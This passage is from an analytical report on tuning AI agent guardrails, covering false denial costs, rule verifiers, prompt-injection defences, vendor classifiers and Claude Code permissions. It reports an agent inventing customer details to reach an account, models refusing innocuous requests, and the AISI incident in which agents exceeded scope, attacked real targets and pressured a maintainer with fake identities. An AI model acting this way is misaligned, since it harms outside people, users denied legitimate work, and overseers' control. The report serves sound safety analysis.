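They also capped conversations at 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B. The cap clearly matters for GLM-4-9B, whose plain agent completed only 17.3% of airline tasks by turn 15, against 28.7% by turn 30. In a separate retail test of GPT-OSS-20B, doubling the limit to 30 raised success by only two points, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain. But success in that test was 5% or less, far below the 21% in the main experiment, so it is weak evidence about the cap.

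If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one. This gap in enforcement had little effect on the results. It occurred in only 28 episodes, one of which ended in success, and counting all 28 as failures would have changed one result by 0.3 points. After more than 95% of rejections, the next proposal passed the verifier, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agents looped or stalled after nearly 85% of interventions.

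The paper's biggest gap for estimating false denials is the lack of a false denial rate. The verifier rejected both forbidden and permitted actions, and Sah and colleagues describe some of its rejections as noise, but they do not count how many were wrong.

The verifier's instructions also left a gap for by far the most common violation, which was inventing customer details. In one episode, a customer was reluctant to give their details, so a plain agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and got into an account. GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail episodes. The instructions in the paper's appendix tell the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such a search to establish identity. A verifier that followed them would approve the search for John Doe. It isn't clear how this fits with the 94% interception rate in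 the same setting, unless the verifier and the later audit counted different things as violations.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, includes this study's result among its four main findings. It quotes the figures correctly and says safe success stayed low "because agents found other unsafe routes". But safe success was just as low for the plain agents, which had no verifier to get around. A simpler explanation is that the models broke the rules constantly and the verifier didn't check for the main way they did it. The review does warn that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

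### When enforcement raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that enforcement can help an agent finish its work. They put four fixed rules in front of the airline tools of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One rule denies a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown allow it. The others cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. Each denial includes a reason, and the agent can then plan again.

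With the rules, an agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of its tasks, compared with 29.6% without them. A repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

The gain arises because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. When the agent wrongly cancels a booking, the database is now incorrect, but the tool reports success and the agent gets no sign that it has failed. Without the rules, such silent errors made up 78% of failures. A denial leaves the database intact, so the agent can still reach the correct result. If the correct result is to refuse the customer, the denial may be enough to complete the task. In one task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation,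 agents with the rules succeeded in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

The benefit disappeared on the retail tools of τ²-bench, which already reject most forbidden requests themselves. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that chance could explain. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a rule deny corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. The bug lowered r in the formula because the agent responded properly to the first denial and then met a false one.

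Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same benchmark with three much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They translated the airline's and the retailer's written policies into logical rules. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The airline gain came almost entirely from cases where FORGE had denied something. Gemini's airline success rate, however, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

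Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their results can be partly cross-checked. Its success rate on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with Reddy's rules, though Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result and describe it as only suggestive. With FORGE, it rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. The two teams used different rules and test software, and both found little or no gain in retail.

These net effects, though, depend on how often agents break the rules. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, a rule denied something in 83 of 250 trials. In the running example, correct denials affect at most 18 tasks in 1,000, so enforcement can prevent far fewer failures, while false denials still ruin about 20 tasks a day. An operator shouldn't expect a 12-point gain when nearly every call is harmless.

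### When fixed rules are costly

FORGE also produced one of the largest losses in these studies. In some AgentDojo runs, the text that tools return contains prompt injections. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent under two policies designed to stop these attacks and measured how many of the 97 harmless tasks it still completed.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
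| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| The same, plus FORGE checking each action's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, plus FORGE denying consequential actions after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The policy in the last row blocks disclosures of confidential information to unauthorized recipients and denies any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. A travel-booking agent that reads a hotel review may therefore be unable to book the hotel. The policy in the middle row can allow the booking because it checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source.

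Both policies use fixed rules and stop nearly all the attacks, but they differ in how closely their rules match the harm. Compared with only repeating the request, the origin check reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed by a quarter, and the broader rule reduced it by 60%. Even a quarter is a large loss, which a team could accept for an agent that handles bank transfers but reject for one that summarizes email.

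Reddy and colleagues show the same variation within a single set of rules. They checked denials by five candidate rules against the benchmark's reference solutions and counted a denial as false if the reference solution includes the call the rule denied.

| Rule | Denials | Correct | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
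| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count can't change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage rule caused 40 of the 63 false denials, and dropping it raised success by 3 points. An operator who looked only at the total would see 80% precision and might leave all five rules in force.

Correct denials don't guarantee better results either. Success rose by 4 points when Reddy and colleagues dropped the passenger-count rule, whose nine denials were all correct. It fell only when they dropped the cancellation rule, and only by 2 points, which seems inconsistent with their conclusion that this rule accounts for most of the 12-point gain. They report no margins of error for these removals, so small differences may be noise, and the false denial counts are stronger evidence for which rule to repair.

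### What makes recovery more likely

Model strength can't fully explain the gap between *The Verifier Tax* and the studies that found gains. The plain GPT-4o mini agent completed 29.6% of the airline tasks, about the same share as GLM-4-9B completed on the older benchmark. Fixed rules raised GPT-4o mini's rate to 42.0%, while a language model acting as verifier brought GLM-4-9B no gain. The benchmarks and simulated customers differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a weak agent can benefit from a correct denial that comes before the damage.

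The effect of a denial also depends on what the agent can do next. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, a group of agents researched drug side effects and had to register with a supervisor before querying a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they received 40 denials, each pointing to a missing step that the agent could take. They registered, tried again, and reached the right answer in all 15 trials, as they had without FORGE. Mean runtime rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

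By contrast, GPT-4o mini failed one airline task in all five attempts because it kept repeating a call that a rule had denied. A good error message makes this less likely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested four messages on small models whose actions had become unsafe because something had changed since they last checked. The denials were correct, so any repeat was a mistake.

| Message to the agent | Agents that tried the unsafe action again |
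| --- | --- |
| The record's version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The record's version changed, with its current state | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| This particular condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

For the refund agent, this would be the difference between "request blocked" and "the customer has not yet confirmed the amount". Reddy and colleagues also used gates that returned reasons, and they acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the message rather than the denial.

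None of these experiments measures recovery from false denials. After a correct denial, the agent can usually fix something, such as a missing confirmation, but after a false one it has often done everything right and may be able to proceed only if a person overrides the rule. A clear, confident denial message could even reduce recovery by leading the agent to drop a legitimate request. Recovery rates from these experiments are therefore probably too high to use as values of r.

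### How often guardrails block harmless work

Measured false-denial rates range from zero to 100%, largely because studies count different things. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* quotes a finding that formal monitors fire on 29.3% of harmless runs, which comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos and colleagues, 2026). Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules in a logic that can express the order and timing of events, and applied them to existing recordings of agents, including about 36,700 runs from AgentDojo.

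The 29.3% figure applies to generic rules, not to rules written for one deployment. The monitors ran on recordings and didn't stop anything, so the figure is the share of harmless runs that triggered an alarm, not the share of tasks that enforcement would have ruined. If the customer-service agent's 10-call tasks triggered alarms at that rate, and alarms were independent across calls, the false denial rate would be about 3.4% per call. If the agent recovered from 80% of those denials, enforcement would ruin between 6% and 7% of tasks.

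*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* made its own measurements for a narrower problem, in which something changes between an agent's read and its action. Suppose a colleague adds a note to an order after the refund agent reads it but before the refund goes out. The note is harmless, but cancelling the order in that interval would not be. The study compared three guards on infrastructure operations such as restarting a job or granting a role. A guard that denies the action if anything in the system has changed blocked 100% of actions after harmless changes. One that denies it if the record itself has changed blocked 80%, and one that checks only the conditions that make the action safe blocked none. In the cases those conditions covered, all three guards stopped every unsafe action.

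The drawback of the precise guard is that somebody has to think of every condition. The study also tested five hazards that the guard's conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it. The precise guard let all five through, while the guards that react to any change caught three.

The rates of 80% and 100% apply only to actions that coincide with a harmless change, and how often that happens varies. In a test with 16 programs changing records at once, the guard that reacts to a changed record wrongly denied 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of those programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were, under the same rule. A false denial rate measured in a quiet week may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in a busy one.

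*AgentPolicyForge* compared detectors on the same proposed calls. It counted a harmless episode as blocked if the detector denied at least one call in it. The ranges in the table cover two sets of test scenarios.

| Detector | Harmless episodes blocked | Harmful episodes missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.7% to 2.8% | 28% to 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2% to 6.6% | 10% to 14% |
| The study's own trained guardrail | 5.9% to 7.5% | about 8% |
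| GPT-6-luna | 15% to 19% | 14% to 17% |
| Phi-4 | 28% to 32% | 15% to 17% |

A detector that blocks more harmless work isn't necessarily safer. Phi-4 blocked about four times as many harmless episodes as the trained guardrail and still missed twice as many harmful ones. The models differ in size, and each ran at a single setting, so the table does not show the best any of them could do.

An agent without a guardrail also refuses legitimate requests. When the policy was in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 refused about 9% of harmless requests, slightly more than the trained guardrail blocked for an agent that had never seen the policy. The guardrail's effect on legitimate requests is therefore the difference between how many are refused with it and how many the agent would have refused without it. The study did not measure how many tasks the agents completed.

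### Measuring recovery for one agent

Because r depends on the agent, the rule and the message, it is better for a team to measure it than to reuse a value from elsewhere. In a test copy of the system, the team can run harmless tasks that the agent normally completes and deny one legitimate call in each, using the real guardrail's wording. If the agent repeats the call, the test should deny it again, as a real rule would. The share of tasks that the agent still completes is an estimate of r. If the guardrail already runs in monitor mode, the team should use the harmless calls that it logged as ones it would deny.

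The test needs a fair number of tasks. If the agent completes 80 of 100, the true value of r could plausibly lie between 72% and 88%. At a false denial rate of 1%, that uncertainty hardly matters for 10-call tasks, since enforcement would ruin between 1% and 3% of them. For 200-call tasks, it would ruin between 21% and 43%.

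## Choosing a mode and threshold for each kind of action

A guardrail should deny an action when allowing it would do more harm, on average, than denying it. This depends on how likely the action is to be harmful and how much damage each kind of mistake would do. Wrongly denying an order lookup does far less damage than wrongly paying a refund, so lookups and refunds will often need different modes.

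### The cut-off for denying a call

Let q be the probability that a particular call is harmful, H the cost of a harmful call that goes through, and D the cost of a false denial. Allowing the call costs qH on average. Denying it costs (1 − q)D on average, because the denial is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Denial is cheaper when

qH > (1 − q)D

which rearranges to

q > D / (D + H)

Suppose a false denial costs the customer-service company $2 and a harmful call costs it $500. The guardrail should then deny any call whose chance of being harmful is above 2/502, or about 0.4%. This includes a call with a one in 200 chance of being harmful. If the guardrail denies 200 such calls, about 199 of the denials will be mistakes, costing $398 in total, but allowing all 200 calls would cost about $500.

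D is an average over all false denials, including those the agent recovers from. If 80% of false denials cost $0.25 in retries and the other 20% ruin a task worth $9, the average is $2. If the agent recovered from 90%, D would fall to about $1.13 and the cut-off to about 0.2%. A clearer denial message can therefore justify a lower threshold by helping the agent recover more often.

The cut-off is a probability, but a detector returns a score, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. The operator needs labelled examples from live traffic to measure what share of calls in each score band is harmful. If one in 100 calls scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 is harmful, and one in 1,000 scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold should be 0.6.

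Another form of the rule works with test data that contains far more attacks than real traffic does. With p as the base rate, the guardrail should deny a call if its score is more than

(D / H) × (1 − p) / p

times as common among harmful calls as among harmless ones. In the running example that is about 2. The team can measure how common a score is in each group from a test set with any mix of the two, and then put in the base rate of its own traffic.

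### Comparing the modes in dollars

The same two prices give a daily cost for each mode. Strict mode here only lowers the threshold, which raises the false denial rate from 1% to 8% and cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5%.

| Mode | False denials | Harmful calls allowed | Cost of false denials | Cost of harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | 0 | 20 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
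| Enforce | about 100 | 2 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Strict | about 798 | 1 | $1,597 | $500 | $2,097 |

Enforcement saves about $8,800 a day compared with monitoring, even though 85% of its denials are wrong. It makes about 5.5 false denials for each correct one, so it saves money whenever a harmful call costs more than about $11, which is 5.5 times the cost of a false denial.

Strict mode stops one more harmful call a day than enforce mode and adds about 700 false denials. The choice between the two modes depends only on the denials that strict mode adds, and 0.14% of those are right, which is below the 0.4% cut-off. Across all of strict mode's denials, 2.3% are right. That figure shows that strict mode is worthwhile compared with monitoring, but it should not be used to choose between strict and enforce.

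Strict becomes the cheaper of the two when H exceeds

D × (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁) / (p(m₁ − m₂))

where f₁ and m₁ are the false denial and miss rates in enforce mode, and f₂ and m₂ are those in strict mode. With the figures above, that happens at about $1,400. With the rates that Anthropic measured for the cautious and the deployed settings of Claude Code's classifier, it would happen at very roughly $780.

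The $10,000 for monitoring assumes that nobody repairs the damage afterwards. Staff who read the log could reverse some of the 18 harmful calls that the guardrail flagged, but to make monitoring as cheap as enforcement, they would have to recover about 98% of the money lost to those calls, at no expense. Monitoring is cheaper when each harmful call does little damage. If a harmful call cost $5 to put right, monitoring would cost $100 a day and enforcement about $210.

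### What the calculation omits

H is usually a guess. Because total cost rises in proportion to H, a team should use its average estimate, which can be much higher than its most likely one. Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that a harmful call costs $500 and a 10% chance that it costs $10,000. The average is $1,450, which makes strict mode slightly cheaper, but a team that used $500 would choose enforce mode.

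Averages also work only for losses that a company can absorb, such as twenty bad refunds a day, and not for the publication of every customer's records. When harm can't be undone, it makes more sense to decide first how many misses are tolerable and then choose the setting with the fewest false denials within that limit.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 to the general public with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology. Anthropic later retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The system still diverts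 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

Attackers also react to the guardrail, but the calculation assumes a fixed miss rate of 10%, as if two harmful calls slipped through each day by chance. Someone who finds a harmful request that the guardrail allows can send it repeatedly, and the measured miss rate doesn't predict this. Twenty repetitions a day would cost another $10,000. Moving to a laxer mode may also attract more attempts, which would raise the base rate used to choose the mode.

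One response is to set the threshold lower than past traffic alone would justify. Anthropic calls the result a "safety margin", a band of requests that its cyber classifiers block even though they are probably fine. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

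The choice of mode can also harm people who have no say in it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders of computer systems have met high refusal rates across the leading AI models. After the launch of Fable 5, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. A few public complaints can't establish a false denial rate, but they show who is affected by false denials. A developer that counted only its own lost revenue would set D too low and choose too strict a mode, while one that counted only attacks on itself would set H too low and choose too lenient a mode.

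D can also depend on the number of false denials. A customer may tolerate one mistaken denial but leave after the third, so a D of $2 measured at a 1% false-denial rate may not hold at 8%.

### Sorting actions by risk

Since D and H vary from one action to another, an operator should work out the mode for each kind of action separately. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says that requiring a person's approval for every action in a live system made agents "nearly useless" during incidents, because they couldn't carry out even routine diagnostic steps. He recommends letting read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, checking reversible changes more tightly, and requiring approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect a lot at once. This is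 one vendor's experience, without measurements, but it agrees with the cost rule.

A team can sort its agent's actions as follows:

1. List what each tool can do, and split a tool where its arguments change the stakes.
2. For each action, establish whether the company can undo it, at what price and until when.
3. Establish how far a single call can reach: one order, one customer, every customer, or people outside the company.
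4. Check whether the agent may have read text from an outsider before it acts, such as a web page or an attached document.
5. Estimate D and H for each class, and choose the cheapest mode that keeps any irreversible harm within the tolerable limit.

The first step matters because the same fraud score could justify denying a large refund and paying a small one. If a harmful refund costs its face value and a false denial still costs $2, the cut-off is 9% for a $20 refund, 0.4% for a $450 refund and 0.1% for a $2,000 refund.

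Reversibility and reach determine H, while exposure to outside text changes the probability of harm. Suppose 2% of calls are harmful after the agent has opened an attachment, instead of the usual 0.2%. Strict mode becomes cheaper than enforce mode once H passes about $137, a tenth of the usual figure. An exposed agent can therefore need a lower threshold for actions that would otherwise be fairly safe. Banning all consequential actions after an agent reads outside text would be too restrictive for most agents, because such a ban stopped many harmless tasks in the FORGE tests.

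For the customer-service agent, the sorting could lead to these settings:

| Kind of action | Example | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads one customer's data | Order lookup | Detector in monitor mode; a fixed rule that the order belongs to the customer in enforce mode |
| Makes a change that the company can undo | New delivery address before dispatch | Enforce, with the usual threshold |
| Makes a change that is hard to undo | Refund | Enforce, with a lower threshold and denial if the guardrail fails |
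| Affects many people and can't be undone | Email to every customer | No access to the tool |

The first row combines two modes because its checks differ in how often they deny legitimate lookups. An ownership rule should rarely deny one, so enforcing it causes little disruption, but a detector with a 1% false denial rate would interrupt many. A read becomes riskier if the agent can send what it has read to someone else, and the message that sends the data out then needs the stricter check.

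Exposure is harder to apply to this agent than to one that works on internal files, because the customer is an outsider too. The team could reserve the lower threshold for tasks where the agent has opened a document or link from the customer.

### Why one mode for everything is wasteful

The dollar comparison above used an average cost of $500 per harmful call. The next table divides the same 10,000 calls and 20 harmful ones into three classes with different costs. The split is invented, and the error rates and the $2 cost of a false denial are the same in every class.

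| Class | Calls | Harmful calls | H | Monitor | Enforce | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookups | 8,000 | 8 | $5 | $40 | $164 | $1,281 |
| Account and order changes | 1,500 | 7 | $280 | $1,960 | $226 | $337 |
| Refunds and other payments | 500 | 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $810 | $479 |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | $500 on average | $10,000 | $1,200 | $2,097 |

Monitoring lookups, enforcing on changes and using strict mode for payments costs $745 a day, 38% less than enforcing on everything. It reduces false denials from about 100 a day to 55, and the harm that gets through from $1,000 a day to $636. Using strict mode for everything would reduce the harm further, to $500, but would cause about 798 false denials a day, most of them on lookups where there is little to protect.

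The payments row also shows a limit of the method. By this calculation, refusing all 500 payments would cost $990, far less than the $8,000 for monitoring them. But no shop could survive that policy, because customers would not put up with a store that never pays refunds. The $2 is the cost of an occasional mistake, so the calculation is reliable only for modes whose false denial rates are close to the one at which the team measured D.

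### Making strict screening cheaper

A strict threshold does less damage if flagged requests are rerouted instead of refused. When the classifiers in Fable 5 flag a request, a less capable model answers it, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. In the running example, reducing the cost of a false denial from $2 to $0.50 would lower the cost per harmful call above which strict mode is cheaper from $1,400 to about $350. At $500 per harmful call, strict mode would then be cheaper.

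Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduce the cost in another way, by sending suspicious requests to a second check. They are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow and block, and are mainly meant to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations with Claude, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

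*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor with two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes its answer. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier, and the system decides using a weighted combination of both scores. Anthropic ran the system in monitor mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

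So fewer than one in 100 of the probe's flags ended in a refusal. The probe would have refused one request in 18 if it had been a standalone guardrail with the same threshold. Its threshold can be that low because a mistaken flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, which makes D tiny.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attacks |
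| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new design has a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the paper's own version of the older design. The paper instead compares the new rate with the 0.38% of 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The two-stage design without a probe refused even less. The reduction in compute is much greater, at about 29-fold compared with the older design. Anthropic's 40-fold figure uses the design that needs the most compute as its baseline.

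The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from ordinary conversations screened for a narrow set of topics, so an operator can't assume that a guardrail for refunds would deny as few calls, although the two-stage design would work well for refunds too.

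### Modes that depend on the user

The same action can need a different mode depending on who requests it, because some requesters are more likely to cause harm. Suppose that, among refund requests with a fraud score of 0.6, 1% of those from anonymous visitors are harmful, compared with 0.1% of those from store managers. A guardrail that denies any request with more than a 0.4% chance of harm should then deny the visitor's request and allow the manager's.

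AI developers apply this idea to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
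| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

In the second category, the harm depends on whether the person has permission to break in. A classifier can't determine this from the request, but vetting the user provides that information.

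In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks requests in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for vetted people and organizations. At release, life scientists could get access to the relaxed biology safeguards through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to add the cybersecurity equivalent soon.

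Fable 5.1 also distinguishes more finely between actions than its predecessor. Everyone can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. Anthropic expected far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than its model Opus 5 produces. On most interfaces, requests that the classifiers flag go to the older Opus 4.8. Customers of Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that scans their code and suggests patches for people to review. The product's limited purpose reduces the need to vet each user.

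OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests to the company's general models, which at the time included GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI measured how often each combination completed requests for advanced tasks, such as developing a chain of exploits:

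| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, guardrails on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, guardrails removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself still refused them. Completion rose only when OpenAI trained a model to refuse less. Before turning off a guardrail to reduce refusals, an operator should check whether the guardrail or the model is causing the refusals. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for most defensive work, because the test covers the most sensitive requests and most defensive work is more ordinary.

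OpenAI combines the exemptions with identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September 2026 it has required individual accounts to have a hardware security key. The key matters because the exemption assumes that a vetted person is less likely to cause harm, and a thief who took over the account would get the same lax mode. OpenAI also encourages customers with coding agents to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run, so the agent's actions are still checked when the user's requests no longer are. The terms for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which governs Daybreak, restrict the exemption to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

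Access to GPT-6 Astra depended on both the user and the capability. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level of cyber risk, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Organizations in Daybreak received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But its most advanced cyber capabilities went only to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend these capabilities to Daybreak Blue later. The company warned that, for everyone else, the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's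 most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI added a specialized model that, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. It went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with extra account security and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relies on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. Some security researchers had complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use openly available models with the guardrails removed. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a denial prevents less harm, so H should include only the harm that the denial would prevent. This argument weakens as the restricted model becomes more capable than the freely available ones.

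### When off is justified

Exempting chosen users is an established practice. Under safeguards it introduced in 2025, Anthropic allowed some users to access models without its classifiers. Off can also make sense when an action can do hardly any harm or the guardrail duplicates another control. In most other cases, monitor mode is better because it leaves the agent just as free and keeps a record.

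Testing is another reason to choose off mode. A test of what a model could do in an attacker's hands has to run without safeguards, or it will measure the safeguards instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran such a test in the summer of 2026. It gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, turned the developers' cyber classifiers off, and let the agents access the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents then went after real targets.

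AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI detected it through its general security monitoring on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm.

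AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. The agents worked under conditions that the public doesn't get, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet. The runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The classifiers were off throughout, so the incident can't show how much of this behaviour they would have stopped.

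The incident is still a useful test of the cost rule. AISI had good reasons to turn the classifiers off, but the people at risk were software maintainers who had no part in the exercise. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. An estimate of H for an agent's actions can likewise become outdated when the model behind the agent changes.

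Running the cyber classifiers in monitor mode would probably not have helped much. The agents' assigned task was hacking, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fire consistently in its own cyber evaluations, so alerts about authorized attacks would have made the important ones hard to find. The exercise needed a check on the target of each action, which could have allowed any attack on the simulated network and blocked everything else. AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises, along with monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

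## Asking a person or letting a classifier decide

A guardrail can also ask a person to approve a suspicious action. A harmless action then goes ahead after a short delay, and the person can stop a harmful one, but only if they read the request before answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented test of whether people read these requests and whether software can review them instead.

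Claude Code's original setting, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides most of those requests instead.

### How people respond to constant prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, much as clinicians learn to dismiss drug alerts. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because even a flawless reviewer would approve 99.8% of calls in the running example, where only 20 in 10,000 are harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is a better clue. They can evidently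 refuse a request that is rare and easy to judge, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Many people turn the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a script can do whatever a shell command can.

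OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff, who use its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority who allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

Asking a person to approve everything can therefore end up close to off mode. This matters for judging auto mode, because many of its intended users already weren't reviewing commands.

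### How auto mode reaches a decision

An action passes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, are on a safe list and run at once. Users and administrators can add rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Some protected files are exceptions.
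3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
5. If it does, a second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

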